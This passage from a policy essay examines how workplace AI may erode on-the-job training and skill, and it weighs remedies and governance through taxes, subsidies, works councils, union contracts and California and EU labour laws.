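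Beginners also used to cover the cost of their training by doing work that clients paid for. The economist Luis Garicano explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. The associate learned the trade, and the fees covered her salary and compensated the partners for teaching her. If AI reviews the contracts, she has much less to offer in exchange for being taught.

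A beginner cannot easily borrow money to pay for training, because a bank cannot repossess what she has learned. In Ide's (2025) model, from *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, beginners start with no savings and wages cannot fall below zero, so they cannot pay the best experts to take them on. AI that does entry-level work raises output at first. But it can slow growth and leave people worse off overall, even if it does not reduce the number of entry-level jobs, because some beginners move to weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. The opposite happens if AI saves the best experts enough time to supervise more beginners.

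Garicano and Luis Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* gives a similarly conditional answer, which depends heavily on how much more a fully trained person produces than a beginner who has only just overtaken the AI. AI takes away the menial work that paid for training, but it may also make trained experts more valuable. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race" between the two effects.

Employment data suggest that beginners have so far fared worse than experienced workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) cites payroll records for Americans aged 22 to 25 in these occupations. By June 2026 their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations; a year earlier the gap had been 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. This fits the theory, but it does not show that firms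 have stopped teaching the juniors they still hire. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thinks that language models have played only a limited part in young people's difficulties.

Catrinescu also extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of seniors. It loses 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on assumptions about how fast AI spreads and learns, so they are too uncertain to plan around, but the delay is plausible. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's seniors direct AI well because they spent years developing their judgment. A firm can rely on that judgment for a long time before it notices that nobody is replacing those seniors.

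### Other reasons the market might favour automation

Acemoglu and colleagues think developers and employers neglect tools that make workers' expertise more valuable. They admit that no authoritative estimates exist and that their evidence for the neglect is anecdotal. They also say such tools may be less profitable simply because they do not work as well, in which case the market has not failed.

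One reason firms automate, according to Korinek and Stiglitz among others, is to reduce workers' share of the proceeds. Suppose a skilled team produces $100, of which $45 goes to wages and $55 to the owners. With a tool that requires less skill, the team produces only $95, but its members become easy to replace and their wages fall to $30. The owners now get $65, so they prefer the less productive tool. A company in conflict with a union has a further reason to choose it, since it also weakens the union's position.

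This is the best supported of the three explanations in this group. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and that this lowers those workers' earnings. The history of machine tools is consistent with this explanation, since some American managers kept programming away from machinists even though plants that shared it with them were more efficient. But neither piece of evidence is about AI assistants, and a firm with the same motive could still need its experts.

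The explanation based on developers' business models is more speculative. Large AI companies know how to build and sell automation software, and Acemoglu and colleagues think these companies may see tools that support workers as a threat to their main source of profit. Start-ups build on the large companies' platforms or hope to sell themselves to them, so they build automation software too. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many useful products these incentives have prevented. If many employers wanted an assistant that teaches, some developer should eventually profit by selling one, as Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede.

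Employers may not know that they want a tool that preserves skill. A salesperson can show in an afternoon that an assistant speeds up work, but not what its users will be able to do in three years. Caosun and Aral note that a tool that uses up skill and one that preserves it both raise output at first, so buyers will tend to prefer whichever raises it more. This seems a more convincing reason why employers might not choose skill-preserving tools than developers' business models, because it applies even when the developer would happily sell either tool and the employer would happily pay for skill.

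The last explanation is developers' belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company trying to build such a system has little reason to spend years on a better assistant for electricians. Developers state this aim openly, so the belief is well documented, but its effect on what employers can buy is not. Neglecting such assistants counts as a failure only if the belief is wrong. If AI able to do all office work arrives within a year or two, developers who ignored assistants for office workers will have made a sound commercial decision.

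### Which remedy fits which failure

Economists have proposed remedies for most of these failures, but a policy that solves one problem may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | Failure it targets |
|---|---|
| Bonuses that depend on workers' later skill | Managers move on before the loss of skill shows |
| Wage subsidies for training | Employers cannot recover the cost of portable skills |
| Equal taxes on labour and software | The tax system makes it cheaper to replace workers than to employ them |
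| A tax on automation | Firms ignore the sales that other firms lose when they cut jobs |
| Research grants and prizes | Developers do too little work on tools that support workers |
| Antitrust enforcement | A few large developers set the direction for everyone else |
| Rights in worker expertise | Firms can train AI on workers' know-how without paying them for it |

A company could adopt the first of these without a change in the law. Caosun and Aral compare it to share awards that executives receive only after several years, or that the company can take back. Shareholders have reason to want it if managers are sacrificing the firm's future output. But the company would have to test what its workers can do without AI, which few companies do now. It would also still have no reason to preserve a skill that mainly benefits the worker or her next employer.

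A subsidy deals with that problem more directly. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment, according to Silicon Continent. If the insurer got back $4,500 of the $5,000 it spends on the claims handler's practice, it would profit as long as it kept more than $500 of the benefit. But some of the money would go to firms that would have trained people anyway, and certifying a course is easier than checking whether workers have kept a skill.

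The American tax system taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to replace them, and Acemoglu and colleagues would tax the two equally. That would encourage firms to employ people, but not necessarily skilled people. An airline that gave uncertified mechanics the Aviation Maintenance Automator would benefit as much, for each dollar of wages, as one that employed certified mechanics. The proposal would do more for skill if it focused on how training is taxed.

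*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a different case for taxation. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, which reduces every firm's sales. In a market of ten equal firms, a firm that cuts jobs bears only about a tenth of that loss, so all ten automate more than is good even for their own profits. Of the policies the paper compares, only a tax on automation fully corrects this. A tax on income from capital does not, and giving workers shares in the firm helps only partly. But the automation tax is meant to prevent lost sales, which a firm would not cause by keeping all its staff and letting their skills decay.

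Grants look more promising for skill, because researchers still don't know how to build an assistant that reliably teaches people while they work. A company that worked out how would struggle to stop others from copying the method, which is a standard reason for public funding. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, and Acemoglu and colleagues would direct some of such funding to designs that help people learn and decide well. A grant could also require testing how well workers perform without the tool, which would avoid some of Gans's doubts about predicting a tool's effect on jobs.

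Somebody would still have to buy these tools. In health care that could be the government, whose insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on care in 2023. It has used payments to change hospitals' technology before. A 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and penalised those that did not, and the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. If Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid a little more to hospitals whose doctors stayed skilled at working without AI, many hospitals would probably start testing those skills.

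Workers' rights over their expertise address a different problem. Employers increasingly train AI on recordings of their best workers, who are in effect teaching their own replacement. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more ownership of what they know, so that they keep a reason to develop it. But it would be hard to decide how much of a system's ability came from any one person, and employers might ask new recruits to sign the rights away. Such rights would also protect the income from a skill better than the skill itself. A translator could collect a fee whenever her employer's system used her old corrections, yet be unable to do the job after five years without translating.

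## Who decides how workplace AI is built and used

Taxes, subsidies and grants can change which AI tools are profitable, but somebody still has to design each tool, choose its settings and organise jobs around it. Different people can make these decisions. A developer decides whether an assistant can give hints at all, a manager decides whether trainees get hints or answers, and a union contract could set how many claims a trainee must settle alone.

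| Who decides | How | What they can change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Design, default settings and updates | The tool and its settings |
| Employers | Purchasing, configuration and discipline | The settings and the job |
| Workers and unions | Joint design, works councils and contracts | Mostly the settings and the job |
| Professions | Licences, exams and standards of practice | Who may do the job and what they must know |
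| The state | Laws and enforcement | All three, but with one rule for many workplaces |

Developers reach the most people because changing a default setting can affect every customer at once. Some have published guidance for their models on unhealthy reliance, but nobody has publicly shown that this guidance leaves workers more skilled.

Employers can undo much of what a developer intended. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call-centre company, used AI in Colombia to analyse video from cameras in its workers' homes. The system logged people as idle if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of people eating at their desks. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) mentions Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her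 trouble with software that scores her empathy. Even if she is good at reassuring patients, she may have to change how she talks to them to get a better score.

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies used AI or algorithmic management, and research that links algorithmic monitoring of performance to strain and exhaustion. The link does not prove that monitoring causes the strain, since employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely.

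### Graphic workers help to design a newspaper tool

In the 1970s, researchers helped local unions in Norway, Sweden and Denmark influence how employers used computers. But the unions could usually choose only among systems that suppliers had already designed. A Stanford University history of this work describes a second wave of projects that tried to create alternatives. The best known is UTOPIA, which began in 1981.

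The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union worked with Scandinavian researchers on software for image processing and for page make-up, the job of fitting headlines, text and pictures onto a newspaper page. According to *Co-operative Design* (2000), the aim was to develop "powerful skill enhancing tools for graphic workers". About fifteen people took part, and the union appointed representatives from Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden to follow the work.

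Graphic workers could not easily judge a machine that nobody had seen from a written specification, so from 1982 the project used mock-ups. According to the Bauhaus Dessau foundation, cardboard boxes, handwritten labels and slide projectors stood in for computers and screens. A typographer could act out the layout of a page and notice, for example, that she needed to see the whole page while cropping a photograph. The designers could then change the tool before anyone wrote the software.

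UTOPIA worked with the newspaper Aftonbladet and with Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher that was developing a text and image system called TIPS. TIPS used some of the project's ideas but did not become a lasting commercial success. From 1985, publishers could also buy page-layout software for an ordinary Macintosh. Like the Manchester lathe, UTOPIA showed that people could design a tool around skilled work, but it did not show that they could sell one.

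Its methods lasted longer, and designers in many countries adopted the practice of building rough prototypes with the people who would use them. Ehn, in *NowHere*, quotes an enthusiastic American editorial from 1985: "Today Scandinavia, tomorrow, perhaps, the rest of the world." But in 1994 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued that such projects had changed little in ordinary Scandinavian workplaces. No well-known study has tested whether the graphic workers ended up more skilled than colleagues who used commercial software. Their unions were also unusually interested in technology, which probably helped the project and makes it harder to copy.

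Today's workers could do much of this more cheaply. With a coding agent, a group of claims handlers could probably build a working prototype within days, then use old claims to compare a version that gives hints with one that gives answers. But they would design only the interface and the instructions, and would still depend on a model someone else had trained.

### What a German works council can block

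German law gives workers more power over a tool's settings than over its design. In a workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there and is legally separate from any union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Lawyers call this right to approve or block a decision co-determination. German courts apply it to any system that can monitor workers in this way, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it for that, so it usually covers an AI assistant that lets the employer see how long each claims handler spends on a claim.

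If the council and the firm cannot agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council therefore has no permanent veto, but it can bargain over who sees the logs, how long the firm keeps them and whether managers may use them to discipline people. It may also ask for training in return for its consent.

A reform in 2021 added three provisions on AI. When a council has to assess an AI system, it no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert, and the employer pays for the expert. Employers must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss still require the council's consent even if AI is used to draft them. None of these provisions gives the council a veto over AI as such.

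Skill loss does not trigger the right in section 87 either. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what staff did in those accounts, so the court found no monitoring that required the council's consent. The result would have been the same however much skill staff lost by using ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, keeping an app's records on a worker's own phone protects her from surveillance, but in Germany it could also deprive her works council of its strongest reason to have a say.

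Section 97 comes closer to protecting skill. If an employer changes people's work so that their skills are no longer sufficient, the council can insist on training and, if necessary, take the dispute to the conciliation committee. For example, if an insurer introduced AI and its claims handlers didn't know how to check the AI's decisions, the council could demand training for them. But if the AI made the job so simple that almost anyone could do it, the handlers' existing skills would still be sufficient, and those skills could fade for years without giving the council a right to insist on training. A council might argue that checking the AI requires skills that fade without practice, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this.

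Research offers little evidence that works councils simply block technology. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a council had less digital technology overall, but that councils encouraged it where many people did physically demanding work. Stegmaier (2012) linked councils to more training by employers. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) could test cause and effect better by studying a 1994 law that exempted some newly founded companies from giving workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. The companies that still had worker representatives on their boards invested more.

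These studies are mostly about older technology, and board seats are different from works councils. Aloisi and De Stefano report a more recent OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show what usually happens, and better jobs do not necessarily make people more skilled. Most small German firms have no works council.

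### What the screenwriters won

American screenwriters have no works councils, but their union bargains with all the major studios at once. Their 2023 strike lasted almost five months. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) reports that writers could return to work from September 27 under an agreement that regulated generative AI.

Under that agreement, a studio cannot count AI as a writer or use AI-generated text to reduce a human writer's credit. It must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. It cannot require them to use AI tools, but they may choose to if the studio agrees. The union also kept the right to challenge the use of writers' work to train AI.

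These terms protect a writer's credit and part of her discretion, but leave her responsible for maintaining her skill. She would not break the contract by relying on AI for every first draft with the studio's consent, even if she lost the ability to write one herself. The agreement also does not guarantee work. The Writers Guild of America says in its *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs, though it does not blame AI for this.

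The 2026 contract, which runs until May 1, 2030, keeps the AI terms and adds a little to them. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The summary mentions no duty to pay. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the change as making such licensing "slightly more onerous". The union also urgently needed money for its health fund, for which it expects at least $321 million in extra contributions. Any union that bargains over AI has to decide how much health cover or pay to give up in exchange for AI terms.

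The terms most likely to develop skill may be in other parts of the contract. The union negotiated a rule that more kinds of programme must employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner. Television writers learn a lot by seeing what happens to a script on set, so this rule could help beginners more than a ban on compulsory AI. An accounting union could similarly bargain for a minimum number of trainees who prepare accounts themselves.

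### A nurse's right to disagree

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575, two bills affecting nurses like Melissa Beebe, who needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert.

AB 1979 covers systems that inform decisions about a patient's care. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which describes the July text, health facilities must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Facilities may not let AI perform, on its own, clinical work that legally requires a licence, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work. The second prohibition effectively bans a medical version of the Aviation Maintenance Automator.

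A court could read "ability" as requiring practice, as it could with "competence" in the EU AI Act, but lawmakers seem to have been thinking mainly of nurses' authority to disagree with an alert. The text also lets trainees use AI during supervised training, and there is no mention in the analysis of a duty to make them work without AI.

AB 2575 would have protected nurses who used that authority. According to the Medical Board of California, the April version barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding a system's output or for relying on it. National Nurses United writes in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that the bill would also have prevented companies from escaping liability by scapegoating the worker who used the tool. Without such protection, a nurse could be disciplined for overriding a correct alert or blamed for following a wrong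 one.

Hospitals and doctors' groups argued in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that workers could override a system "without review or supervision", and that a hospital could face liability for disciplining or retraining someone who made a harmful error. This objection is serious, and evidence that doctors often reject correct advice from AI strengthens it. But that evidence supports reviewing overrides rather than forbidding them. A hospital could let a nurse act immediately, have another clinician review the case afterwards, and discipline her only if her decision was careless given what she knew.

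Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. His objection is mainly a reason to have someone else decide them, such as a panel of clinicians. His decisions leave nurses with a law that preserves their judgment but no new protection from punishment for using it. It is too early to know whether AB 1979 will change how often they override alerts, or whether patients will benefit.

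Professional standards might not preserve skill. Doctors must treat patients with the skill that careful doctors in similar circumstances ordinarily have, so if most doctors lose the same unaided skill, the standard could fall too. A licensing exam taken without AI would prevent that for new doctors, but experienced doctors would need to be retested.

### Laws on algorithmic management

Most workers have neither a licence nor a strong union, so their protection depends more on general employment law. The table shows where the main measures stood in early December 2026.

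| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Employers must tell workers and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk system | Applies from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Gives people who work through apps information about automated systems and human review of important decisions | Deadline for national laws passed on December 2, 2026 |
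| EU Quality Jobs Act | Could extend rules on algorithmic management to ordinary jobs | European Commission proposal expected in December |
| California SB 7 | Would have regulated automated decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California SB 947 | Bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone | Signed September 30, 2026, takes effect July 1, 2027 |

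The AI Act's duty to inform workers does little to protect their skills. It requires employers to tell workers about a system, but not to negotiate over it. It also covers only high-risk employment systems, which usually include software that ranks workers by performance but not assistants that only help a lawyer draft contracts or a mechanic diagnose a fault.

The Platform Work Directive goes further for delivery riders and drivers. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that these workers will be able to contest automated decisions that affect their working conditions. Office and hospital staff get these rights only if they too work through a platform.

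Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to close this gap by requiring employers to assess a system's risks to equality, health and safety, autonomy and collective rights before and during its use. Employers would also have to suspend harmful systems. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before its installation gives them no real influence, so unions should bargain over its design and introduction. Their list of risks covers discretion, which they call autonomy, but not skill. Lawmakers could add a question to the assessment about what workers will still be able to do without the system after two years.

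The Commission had hoped to adopt its proposal in early December. On December 1, before publication, EFBWW, a federation of building and woodworkers' unions, was still rallying for a stronger version. After publication, the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text.

California has moved faster. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even the most harmless tools. SB 947 is narrower. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, a person must review and corroborate any decision to discipline or dismiss a worker that relies mainly on AI. Workers will have a right to know that AI was involved and to request the data behind the decision. *California Closes Legislative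 Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law firm's summary, gives the bill's effective date.

This human review would help a worker whom software wrongly flagged as idle. It would do less for the NaviHealth employees who allegedly risked dismissal for departing from an algorithm's forecast. A manager could confirm from other records that an employee had missed the target and dismiss her anyway, because the review concerns whether the decision has support, not whether the employer should have set such a target.

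Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, Johnson reports. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called this "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said much remained to be done. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists measures including a ban on AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions, which might cover an empathy score like Pillion's, and a rule that public school employees must be human. Teachers at a school that follows this rule could still lose the ability to plan a lesson.

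### Should workers have the final say?

Workers have a strong claim to some control over workplace AI. They know details of the job that managers and developers miss, and they bear losses that the employer may not count, such as losing a skill that would have helped them find another job. Acemoglu and colleagues note that workers as a group have little influence over AI today. But giving them the final say would create problems.

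Existing staff may use their power against newcomers and customers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the main professional association for American doctors has for decades resisted letting other health workers take on more of doctors' tasks. AB 1979, which a nurses' union sponsored, could have a similar effect. In a village clinic with a technician and an excellent AI system but no doctor or nurse, a ban on AI directing the technician in licensed work would protect patients from an unqualified person's mistakes, but it might also leave them without care. The ban would preserve licensed workers' pay in either case, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether protecting patients or protecting pay is the stronger motive.

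Employers and developers also have interests at stake, so a conflict of interest cannot be enough to exclude workers from these decisions. It is more useful to limit what workers control. A mechanic can have a say in whether the AMT Assistant records her every move without having the right to stop others from using it. Workers who want to keep others out should have to show that the newcomers' results are worse. A regulator could test the technician and the AI together, as it would test a new drug.

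Workers may also prefer a tool that erodes their skill. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some may resist AI that requires new expertise or different habits, and many people in experiments just asked for the answers. A works council elected by tired claims handlers might well reject an assistant that often asks them to work through problems themselves.

Sometimes people choose the easy option only because their colleagues do. If a manager ranks ten handlers by speed, anyone who practises without AI will fall behind, even if all ten would like to practise. A collective rule that gives everyone two hours a week to practise, and leaves those hours out of the ranking, solves this. If the handlers understand the loss of skill and still vote for the easy tool, respect for their discretion is a good reason to accept the vote, but only if the skill mainly benefits them and passengers or patients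 don't depend on it.

The hardest problem is that people who have not been hired yet cannot vote on how AI is used. If a firm offers its senior accountants a 3% raise for automating the work that trains juniors, the seniors may accept. They already have the expertise, and fewer trainees would make it scarcer. Craft unions have long limited the number of apprentices for this reason.

German law partly addresses this by letting trainees and employees under 18 elect representatives, who attend works council meetings and vote on matters that mainly affect them. A union that covers a whole occupation also has some reason to care about future members, as the screenwriters' rule on production jobs suggests. But trainees' representatives lose their influence if the firm stops hiring trainees, and a union may still put its current members first.

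Future trainees, patients and passengers have no vote in the workplace, so the state has to protect them. It could require beginners in some occupations to pass exams without AI, and it could help pay for the practice they need. Works councils or unions could have a binding say over monitoring, overrides and time for practice, with a neutral committee to settle disputes. Employers would still choose which tools to buy, and developers would still build them, but an employer could not suddenly remove workers' discretion through a software update.
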